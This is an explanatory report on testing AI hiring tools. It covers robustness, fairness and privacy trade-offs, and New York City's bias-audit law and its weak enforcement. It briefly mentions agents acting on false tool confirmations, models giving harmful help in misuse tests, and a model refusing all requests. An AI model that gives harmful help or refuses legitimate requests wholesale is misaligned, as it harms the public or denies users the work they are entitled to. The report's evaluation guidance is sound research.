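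### Faults in the rest of the system

Even if a hiring model is robust, the software that reads CVs can crash and pass it a blank page. In a fault test, the tester causes such failures on purpose, preferably in a copy of the system that holds no real applications. The system should retry or alert a recruiter, rather than score the applicant as having no experience.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures fault robustness as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. Reports of this ratio should include both accuracies, because a much less accurate agent can score higher. An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.90, while one whose accuracy falls from 40% to 38% scores 0.95.

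Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. Most coped well when tools timed out or returned errors, and when the researchers renamed or rearranged the data the tools supplied. The researchers caution that these are only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

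*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected faults that, unlike an error message, gave the agent no obvious warning. In one, an airline's booking system confirmed a change that it had not made. An agent could discover this by looking up the booking again, but it might first tell the customer that the flight had been changed.

The group ran 1,191 such tests on five agent set-ups. In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of these runs. A tester who reported that agents had ignored the evidence in all 44 runs could be wrong about the other 27. The false information misled the agent every time, but the remedies differ, because some agents need to check sooner and others need to take more notice of what they have already read.

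### Rewording, long documents and misuse

Language models can give different answers when the same request is worded differently. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning. The models varied widely in how robust they were to the rewording, and the latest ones were generally only modestly better. The researchers found it counterintuitive that models could handle technical failures but have trouble with rephrased instructions.

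Results vary somewhat even without rewording. When Rabanser and colleagues ran identical tasks five times, agents often succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A tester should therefore also repeat the tasks in their original wording, and attribute only the extra variation to rewording. Testers should also check the tasks themselves. Of the 50 airline tasks in one of their two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 because the other 24 had faulty answers or unclear instructions. Each remaining task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of the score.

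An agent that copes with each problem separately may still fail when they occur together. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests for this by combining three levels of rewording and distraction, with and without tool faults. Its experiments used older models and only two runs for each combination, so the design is more useful than the results.

To test how a model handles long inputs, the tester keeps the question and the relevant facts the same but adds irrelevant text and moves the facts to different places. For a screening tool, this could mean putting the same qualification on the first page of an application in one test and on the twelfth in another. A model that can find one fact in a long document may still fail to combine several, so the test should include both tasks if the product has to do both.

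Misuse tests measure how often a model gives harmful help when it should refuse. The result depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%. A test report should state the number of attempts, who judged the answers and how much help counted as harmful. If it compares models, it should also give the underlying rates. A 12-fold difference, like the one CAISI found between agents running on DeepSeek's model and on US models, could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%.

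Testers should also measure how often the model refuses legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score for resisting misuse. As with privacy attacks, a low success rate applies only to the methods tried.

### What a robustness audit should include

Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and drew from them 43 requirements that any robustness audit should support. Several of these, such as the requirement that auditors name the version and settings of any testing tool, would prevent the problems described above.

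In a survey in July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated each requirement from 1 to 5. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree". Support was highest, at 88.3%, for making audit tools compatible with the systems they assess, and lowest, at 71.9%, for using risk to decide which stakeholders to involve.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because the survey asked whether audits should do a series of sensible things, and respondents did not have to choose between them or pay for them. Most respondents had little experience of assessing or auditing robustness. About 40% had less than a year, and another 41% had between one and three years. Only 8.3% of the people invited replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on audits.

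The written comments are more useful than the ratings. Several practitioners said auditors should check whether a protective measure works, not just whether the provider has one. Others wanted lighter requirements for low-risk systems. Two people noticed that the list did not cover models, data and services from outside suppliers, so Owotogbe and colleagues added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated.

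Nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit. Owotogbe and colleagues propose asking several auditors to assess the same system and comparing the tests they choose and the conclusions they reach, if possible alongside audits done without the requirements.

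## Judging the three results together

Reformatting the CVs lowered the invented hiring model's accuracy from 80% to 74%, which is within the agreed tolerance of 8 percentage points. The results look worse for one of the groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions on the original CVs | 480 of 600 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Right decisions on the reformatted CVs | 456 of 600 (76%) | 284 of 400 (71%) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |
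| Fall in accuracy | 4 points | 9 points | 6 points |

The 8-point tolerance should apply to each group separately, because members of group B gain nothing from the model's more stable performance on group A. Under that rule, the model breaches the tolerance for group B.

Reformatting the CVs can also make the model fail the fairness test. Suppose the model makes 60 new errors, corrects none of its old ones, and rejects a qualified applicant each time. It then selects 276 of 600 people from group A (46%) and 140 of 400 from group B (35%), so the impact ratio falls from 0.88 to 0.76, below the 0.8 limit. If it instead selects an unqualified applicant each time, the selection rates are 54% and 53% and the ratio is 0.98. Accuracy is the same in both cases. A fairness tester who used only the original CVs and a robustness tester who reported only overall accuracy could therefore both do their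 tests correctly, report a pass, and miss the fall to 0.76.

Passing all three tests also means little if different versions of the model passed them. A provider that fails a privacy test may retrain the model with more noise and pass, but its fairness result then describes a model it no longer sells. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, list studies in which measures to improve each of fairness, privacy and resistance to manipulation worsened the other two. The list shows that these harms can happen, but not how often.

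### Privacy noise and small groups

Developers usually train a model on small batches of records. For each record, the software calculates a change that would make the model fit that record better. To provide differential privacy, it limits the size of each change and adds random noise to the total. Unusual records tend to produce large changes, which the limit reduces most, and a small group has few records in each batch to outweigh the noise.

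In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits, using only 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Ordinary training gave 97% accuracy on the 8s and 99% on the 2s. The cap alone or the noise alone reduced accuracy on the 8s to 93%. Together they reduced it to 77%, while accuracy on the 2s fell only to 98%. This was a large loss of accuracy for a weak guarantee, since an epsilon of 6.23 lets one person's data make a result about 500 times as likely. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a similar pattern with darker-skinned faces and with tweets in African-American English.

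Later results are more mixed. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) compared private and ordinary training on six datasets. Private training reduced overall accuracy on all six and widened the accuracy gap between groups on four, but it widened the gap in selection rates on only two of the five datasets where that measure applied. Tuning the training settings for the private model narrowed the accuracy gap on three of the six, although the tuning can itself leak some information.

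Strong privacy can even appear to improve fairness. In *FAIRPLAI* (2025), differences between groups shrank on average as privacy became stronger, but performance fell too. This may be because heavy noise makes a model's decisions more random, an explanation Demelius and colleagues take from earlier work. A model that chose at random would look fair, as it would with paired prompts, so testers should always report accuracy next to fairness.

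*Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) argues that privacy and equal performance do not inherently conflict, and warns organisations not to blame privacy protections for failures that have other causes. The warning is useful because outsiders would find it hard to check such an excuse. They would need the results of an otherwise identical model trained without the noise added for privacy.

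Small groups also have the most to gain from privacy protection. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) explains why with an approximation. If groups differ enough for the model to learn about each one largely separately, removing one record changes the model's output for that record by an amount inversely proportional to the number of training records from its group. The larger the change, the easier it is to tell that the record was in the training data. With 600 training records from group A and 400 from group B, the effect would be 1.5 times as large for group B as for group A. For a group with 20 records, it would be 30 times as large as for group A.

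Suleymanov and colleagues' experiments on six real datasets fitted this account. Smaller groups' data leaked more, and adding noise reduced the leaks but left accuracy for some of these groups close to guessing. Techniques for improving fairness sometimes reduced a small group's exposure and sometimes shifted the risk between groups, so the researchers also reject the idea that fairness and privacy inevitably conflict. They recommend measuring fairness, privacy and accuracy together for each group. Suppose an attack identifies 14 of the 1,000 training records in the invented example. The overall rate is 1.4%, which is within the 2% limit, but if ten of those 14 are among group B's 400 records, that group's rate is 2.5%.

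There is little evidence on language models. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) tested VaultGemma, a small Google model and the only public language model they knew of that was trained with differential privacy from the start. Given pairs of similar sentences, VaultGemma favoured the stereotyped one 58% of the time, compared with 63% and 64% for two ordinary Gemma models (50% is neutral). It was not consistently less biased than those models in the text it wrote. On the BBQ bias benchmark, its accuracy on questions with a clear answer was about what guessing would give, so its apparent neutrality there is not evidence that it is unbiased. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of privacy, because one of the ordinary models was larger than VaultGemma and the other came from a newer generation.

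### Training against attack

The usual way to make a model resist attack is to train it on altered inputs. The software searches for the small change to a training example that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to produce the correct output for the altered example. The model's outputs become stable under small changes to its training examples but much less stable under small changes to new ones, and a privacy attacker can exploit the difference.

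Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) measured this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*. A robustly trained model withstood attacks on 96% of its training images but only 47% of new ones. When the researchers guessed whether an image had been in the training data, they were right 57.43% of the time for an ordinary model and up to 75.67% for the robust one, compared with 50% for random guessing. These accuracies are averages, so they are poor evidence of how many records an attacker could identify with near certainty.

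The standard membership inference attack can miss this leak. On a set of clothing pictures, an attack that used only the model's confidence was right 57.1% of the time for the ordinary model and 58.3% for the robust one, which would suggest that robust training barely reduced privacy. But an attack that altered each picture first was right 64.5% of the time for the robust model. Privacy testers therefore need to know whether the provider used robust training.

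Robust training can also help some groups less than others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared error rates across classes of CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Class | Errors after ordinary training | Errors after robust training | Errors under attack after robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
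| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Without robust training, the attack succeeded every time in all four classes. Robust training helped least with cats and also added the most errors on unaltered cat pictures. Group size cannot explain this, because every class had the same number of images. Xu and colleagues explain it with a simplified case of two classes, one more varied than the other. Preparing for attacks is like moving both classes closer to the boundary between them. The best boundary then shifts into the more varied class, which raises that class's errors and lowers the other's.

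Cats and cars are not social groups, so these figures do not measure discrimination. The same mechanism could plausibly affect applicants with unusual careers, but an assessor would have to test whether it does. Researchers have proposed several remedies, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the fairness of robustly trained models as unsatisfactory.

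The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) traces many of these conflicts to rare examples. A model may have to memorise some of them to work well for small groups. Memorised records are easier to identify, and both privacy noise and robust training can make the model lose what it learned from them. This explanation is persuasive, but it does not predict how large the conflict will be in a particular product. The provider should repeat the other tests after any change made to pass one of them.

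### Who sets the limit

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that deciding what accuracy is "appropriate" under the AI Act means deciding how much harm is tolerable, and expects the European standards to leave this decision mostly to providers. Providers have an interest in a lenient limit. The employer knows the job better but may care little about rejected applicants, who have the most at stake and usually have no say.

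Whoever sets the limit should do so before anyone collects data, when Agarwal and Agarwal would have developers decide it. It would then be harder to excuse a large gap after seeing it, as Autischer and colleagues did with age.

A limit can be absolute, or relative to another product or to the people the system replaces. The figures for the rival model and the recruiters in this table are also invented.

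| Kind of limit | Test of the invented model's impact ratio of 0.88 | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | At least 0.8 | Pass | The number may be arbitrary |
| Relative to an alternative | At least a rival model's 0.95 | Fail | All the available products may be poor |
| Relative to the human process | At least the recruiters' 0.75 | Pass | A biased process sets a low bar |

Comparing software with people is hard to do well. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether software should match the average person or the best one, and point out that the answer depends on its role. A skin cancer detector that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, but one that adds a check for people who would otherwise see only a general practitioner might be useful at a lower standard. Software should arguably be held to a higher standard than people because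 its decisions can be harder to contest. In hiring, a model that many employers use may reject the same applicant at all of them, whereas different recruiters make different mistakes.

For a hiring tool, the best rule is probably to require that it meet an absolute minimum and do no worse than the current process. The minimum stops a biased employer from using its own record as an excuse, and the comparison stops a mediocre model from replacing good recruiters. To make the comparison fair, recruiters would have to judge the same applications as the model, including the reformatted ones.

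The public could also help set priorities. Bosri and colleagues asked 777 people in the United States to choose between properties in four settings. In hiring, 76% put fairness ahead of preventing membership inference, but 68% put accuracy ahead of fairness. For mortgages, 60% put privacy ahead of fairness. These answers suggest one ranking of the properties would not suit every use. They are weaker evidence of how much bias people would accept, because the survey's example of bias was a system that favoured brunettes, and respondents might have answered differently about race. A majority's willingness to accept bias also does not make it fair to the minority.

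In the same survey, 76% found human hiring decisions acceptable and 44% found automated ones acceptable. Many people would presumably not be satisfied with a model that only did as well as recruiters.

### Sampling uncertainty

The invented model's impact ratio in this recruitment round was 0.88, and if the claim covers only this round, there is nothing to estimate. A buyer wants to know about future rounds, though, and for that purpose the 1,000 applicants are a sample. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio is:

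0.88 × e^(±1.96 × s), where s = √(1/176 − 1/400 + 1/300 − 1/600) ≈ 0.070

The numbers under the root are the people selected and the total applicants in each group. The interval runs from about 0.77 to 1.01, so the data are consistent with both a breach of the four-fifths rule and equal selection rates. With a tenth as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would run from 0.57 to 1.35.

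The other invented results have similar problems. The figures for reformatting assume again that the model makes 60 new errors and corrects none.

| Measure | Limit | Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | At least 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.77 to 1.01 | Inconclusive |
| Training records identified | At most 2% | 1.4% | 0.8% to 2.3% | Inconclusive |
| Decisions changed by a misspelling | At most 2% | 1.5% | 0.8% to 2.5% | Inconclusive |
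| Fall in accuracy after reformatting, everyone | At most 8 points | 6 points | 4.6 to 7.7 points | Within the limit |
| Fall in accuracy after reformatting, group B | At most 8 points | 9 points | 6.4 to 12.2 points | Inconclusive |

The data settle only one of the five questions, although a report that compared only the results with the limits would show four passes and one failure. The data give good evidence that reformatting harms group B more than group A, since the 5-point difference between the groups has an interval of about 1.8 to 8.2 points.

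An inconclusive result still requires a decision, which depends on who carries the burden of proof. For a tool that affects people's jobs, the provider should carry it, because the provider can collect the data more easily and profits from the sale. The provider would then have to withdraw the fairness claim or collect more data. If the selection rates stayed the same, it would need about 2,050 applicants for the lower end of the interval to reach 0.8.

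Requiring a model to pass several tests also makes a good model more likely to fail by chance. If a model that meets all its limits has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it will pass all three only 73% of the time. Testing each group separately adds opportunities to fail. Larger samples are a better remedy than looser limits, which would also let bad models through.

### Single scores and traffic lights

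Most buyers cannot weigh an epsilon of 3 against an impact ratio of 0.85, but a single score lets them rank products. Its designer also has to state how much each property counts. Agarwal and Agarwal suggest that agencies buying AI systems could require fairness ratings as a condition of eligibility. A provider that reports each measure separately still makes a value judgement because, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, it has to decide how strict each limit should be.

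An average lets a strength in one area offset an unrelated weakness in another. A system that scores 90 for fairness, 90 for robustness and 30 for privacy has the same average as one that scores 70 for each, even though good robustness does not help someone whose medical history the model reveals.

Multiplying scores penalises weaknesses more but still hides them. Tenorio and colleagues used such a score, called ICAT, for language models:

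ICAT = L × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50

L is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a relevant sentence to an unrelated one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotyped sentence. On one test, an ordinary Gemma model had an L of 90.3 and an S of 57.6, for a score of 76.7. A model with no preference for stereotypes and an L of 76.7 would get the same score, so a developer choosing between them would need to know which one was biased.

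Even accuracy combines different kinds of error. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app could score about as well without ever detecting it.

Traffic-light labels are easier to read than scores but exaggerate small differences. If the invented model selected 160 people from group B, its impact ratio would be exactly 0.80 and its fairness label would be green, but if it selected 159, the label would be red. A better label would be green only if the whole interval met the limit, red only if the whole interval missed it, and amber otherwise. Under that rule, the invented model would be amber for fairness.

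A system's overall label should match its worst result, including the worst result for any group, because an average could hide a failure. But nearly every system might then be rated amber, particularly where groups are small, and buyers would ignore the label. They would need the separate results to see whether an amber system lacks data or is close to failing. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU could not rely on a label alone anyway, because the AI Act requires their technical documentation to give accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend the systems to be used.

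## What New York's compulsory bias audits showed

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that in July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers must publish the results, and researchers and the State Comptroller have since examined both the audits and the city's enforcement, so the law is probably the best documented trial of a compulsory, published assessment. Few employers published anything, and readers could seldom tell from a published audit how the tool treated that employer's own applicants.

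### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. The duties fall on these deployers, although most rent their tools from a provider. A city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and started enforcing them on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

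A deployer has three main duties:

- It must have an independent auditor examine the tool no more than a year before using it.
- It must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- It must tell candidates that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor reports the selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the sample median. Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They must state how many applicants they excluded because their group was unknown.

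The law sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.3 can publish it and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. According to Wright and colleagues, the law was meant to let applicants make informed choices and give employers a reason to use fairer tools. But the law does not require employers to offer another way to apply, so an applicant who distrusts the tool may have to look for a different job. Employers that break the law face penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

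Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. The law applies if they rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer that let the invented hiring model select applicants on its own would be covered, but one that gave the model's output 30% of the weight and an interview 40% could fall outside the law.

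### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and analysing the audits. The city keeps no public register, so they searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024, which contained 116 audits in all because a report can cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

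Old audits were also hard to track because some employers posted a new one at the same web address, overwriting the old one. The group found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, but outsiders cannot tell.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |
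| Sex or race unknown for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| Date of the tool's first use not identifiable, although the law requires it | 86% of audits |
| Job or position not identifiable | 62% of audits |
| Test data used in place of real applicants | 16% of reports |
| Type of data not identifiable | 9% of reports |

The 53% figure does not mean that half the tools discriminate, because low ratios can arise by chance. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women. An audit can contain 14 combined race and sex groups, some of them tiny, so one will often fall below four-fifths of the highest rate by chance. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

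Most audits can include an impact ratio below 0.8 even if most ratios are above it, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with an earlier one. In the 13 audit reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Those reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, so if 4% were low, the average report would have about one low ratio.

Ratios above 1 should be impossible, because the law requires dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Most came from audits by DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes led it to compare groups with one that did not have the highest rate. In another audit, the auditor apparently ignored groups that made up less than 2% of the data when choosing the comparison group, but still reported ratios for them.

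This choice can change the other groups' ratios. Suppose the invented example had a third group, with 1% of the applicants and a selection rate of 60%. If the auditor used group A's 50% as the highest rate, the third group would have a ratio of 1.2 and group B would keep its 0.88. If the auditor used the third group's 60%, group B's ratio would fall to 0.73, so a group with 1% of the applicants would have moved group B below the 0.8 limit.

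A high selection rate is not always good for applicants either. Two of the tools looked for signs of cheating in tests, one by checking for plagiarism and the other by analysing images. Gerchick and colleagues left these out of their analysis of impact ratios because applicants would not want to be selected.

### Test data, pooled data and scores

Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. Some used random numbers as applicants' scores, so their audits contain no evidence about the real tool. Other test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

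Most reports (75%) used data from real applicants, but the law lets auditors pool records from several employers. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring. Pooling can hide a low ratio at one employer, as it did for the second employer in the invented example. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the report.

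Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results that appeared more than once without explanation, which they call silent duplicates. The audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the provider HireVue seemed to share some underlying analyses. Pooled data could be an innocent explanation. Even so, the 116 audits provide less independent evidence than 116 separate analyses would.

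The measure for scoring tools has a separate flaw. It compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview everyone in the top half. Suppose a tool scores 600 people from group A and 400 from group B, and half of each group scores above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 100 people with the highest scores, and 80 of them are from group A, the selection rates are 13.3% and 5%, for a ratio of 0.38. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), cited by Gerchick and colleagues, examined the measures in the draft and final rules and proposed alternatives. They argue that these better account for cut-off scores and for differences in how scores are distributed.

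Some companies nonetheless drew confident conclusions from these audits. One audit based entirely on test data included a traffic-light dashboard that showed every result as green. A provider wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not appear to include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even where it did not know which group most applicants belonged to, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool on anything. The law has no pass mark, so nobody could say that these verdicts were wrong under its rules.

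### Applicants whose group is unknown

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and in several audits they far outnumbered those who did. To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rate a group could have if every unknown applicant belonged to it:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

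The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit applies if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the highest group's published rate gives the corresponding limit for the impact ratio.

In the invented example, the model selected 176 of 400 known applicants from group B, and another 100 applicants did not state their group. If all 100 were in group B and the model rejected them, the group's selection rate would be 176/500, or 35.2%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 276/500, or 55.2%. Group A's rate is 50%, so the published ratio of 0.88 could really be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.10. (Above 1, group B would have become the group selected most often.)

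By this method, the true value could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the published impact ratios for which the group could calculate limits. This shows how little the audits establish, and is not an estimate of how many tools are biased. For the smallest demographic groups, such as Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, the ratio could take any value if even a few applicants' demographics were unknown.

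The researchers acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. Under a milder assumption, that unknown applicants are divided between groups in the same proportions as known ones, the share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 dropped from 70% to 28%. The researchers doubted that this assumption would hold in practice either, because earlier research suggests that people who withhold their details differ from those who give them.

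| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio for group B | Highest ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|
| All are in group B | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| 60 are in group A and 40 in group B, and group A's rate stays at 50% | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 60 are in group A and 40 in group B, and both rates can change | 0.73 | 1.08 |

The invented model just meets the 0.8 threshold in the second row only because the calculation holds group A's rate fixed. If the model had selected all 60 unknown applicants from group A and none of the 40 from group B, the rates would be 54.5% and 40%, and the ratio 0.73. An auditor who publishes such limits therefore needs to state the assumptions behind them for every group.

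### Why a missing audit proves little

In a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 students acted as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). The researchers argue that this evidence cannot show that almost all the employers were breaking the law.

When an employer has no visible audit, nobody can establish from public information whether it has complied with the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". The employer may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or sent its notices by email. Or it may be in breach because it has not heard of the law, is still looking for an auditor, or has decided to withhold a bad result. The researchers could therefore measure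 how many employers showed that they complied, but not how many broke the law.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring one. This may partly explain why the published ratios looked so good. If employers with poor results tend to withhold them or decide that the law does not apply, the published audits will make hiring tools overall look fairer than they are.

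### The State Comptroller's audit

A regulator could resolve many of these doubts by asking employers what they use. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a report (2024-N-6) on whether the city had asked them between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the city's system for enforcing the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

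DCWP had relied mainly on complaints. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received only two about automated hiring tools in the period. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 information line, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Applicants also rarely know what software an employer used or how much it influenced the decision, so the low number of complaints was poor evidence of compliance.

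The city had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, though one company could account for several. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. The city had taken the companies' names from research at Cornell University and from the American Civil Liberties Union, which had listed employers with published audits. Its review therefore covered companies that had made some attempt to comply and missed those that had published nothing.

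Lack of expertise was part of the problem. In June 2025, before the Comptroller reported, DCWP's then commissioner told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job when the law passed (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's Office of Technology and Innovation could have helped, but the Comptroller found that DCWP had not consulted it when judging possible violations. The Comptroller also found that DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook.

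DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer reviews of audits and more use of outside expertise. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding breaches without them, or fully investigate all the possible breaches the Comptroller had identified.

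Timko and Schmidt give the fullest account of this reply. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and conducted a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample, so stricter enforcement would probably bring the firm more business. Still, the city's defence is weak on the facts they report. An agency that waits for complaints, and does not find out why it gets so few, would have no evidence of widespread non-compliance even if non-compliance were widespread.

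The agency became more assertive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use and expects tougher enforcement in general. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. But the agency is also pursuing personalised pricing, hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, so it can't give bias audits its full attention. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office within DCWP to handle complaints about AI.

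### What the researchers would change

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws that require audits.

| Problem in New York | Recommended change |
|---|---|
| Audits are scattered across websites | The enforcing agency publishes every audit in one place, and employers use a standard web address |
| New audits replace old ones | Employers keep past audits available |
| Formats vary and details are missing | Auditors use a machine-readable format with the tool's version, date of first use and data period |
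| Audits cover only sex and race | Auditors test more characteristics, such as disability, pregnancy and age |
| Auditors struggle to get data | The law gives auditors more access to the system |
| Many applicants' groups are unknown | Auditors report results for these applicants and the range of possible ratios |
| Pooled data and median scores hide actual use | Auditors explain how they combined data and measure results at realistic cut-off scores |
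| Auditors devise their own verdicts | Published guidelines govern how results lead to a verdict |
| Readers cannot tell who acts on the results | Employers name those responsible and explain how they decide about bias |
| Enforcement is weak | Employers register an audit before using a tool, and face clear penalties if they do not |

The first three would cost little and would have saved the researchers most of their searching. Registration would only partly address null compliance, because an employer that had decided the law did not cover its tool would not register. Guidelines for verdicts would need a limit to compare the results with, and the city avoided the political decision of choosing one.

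Reporting results for unknown applicants would help, but it could still leave a wide range of possible impact ratios. Suppose the invented model had selected 48 of the 100 unknown applicants. If all 100 belonged to group B, the impact ratio would be 0.90. If the 48 were all from group A and the 52 rejected were all from group B, the ratio would be 0.73. Persuading more applicants to state their group would narrow the range more reliably. The researchers accept that many of their ten proposals would be hard to carry out, and that all ten together would probably not make audits effective.

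New York's experience is much better evidence about publishing audits than about reducing discrimination. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law had reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to monitor. The audits began with the law, so there are no earlier ones to compare them with. They cover the software but not the recruiters who act on its results. They also do not test privacy or robustness, for which auditors have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

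New York's law is weakly enforced and has no pass mark, so its results can't show what a stricter law would achieve. Judging by the summary in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), two newer state laws won't show this either, because neither state requires employers to publish a bias audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and required them to notify employees when they use it. Connecticut will require employers to disclose automated hiring tools from October 2027, and its courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases.

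## Making sure the assessors can be trusted

New York's law lets employers and providers choose and pay the auditors of their own hiring tools. Even an honest, competent auditor knows that it could lose the next contract if its report is unwelcome. Financial auditors, product testers and vehicle inspectors have had this problem for decades, so there is some evidence about which remedies work.

### What a paying client can influence

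A client can get a flattering report from an honest auditor by limiting what the auditor examines. Suppose the provider of the invented hiring model gives an auditor data from the first employer, where the impact ratio is 0.88, but not from the second, where it is 0.76. The provider also limits the scope to ordinary CVs, so the auditor never tests the model on reformatted ones. The auditor calculates everything correctly, and the provider announces that independent experts have found its model fair.

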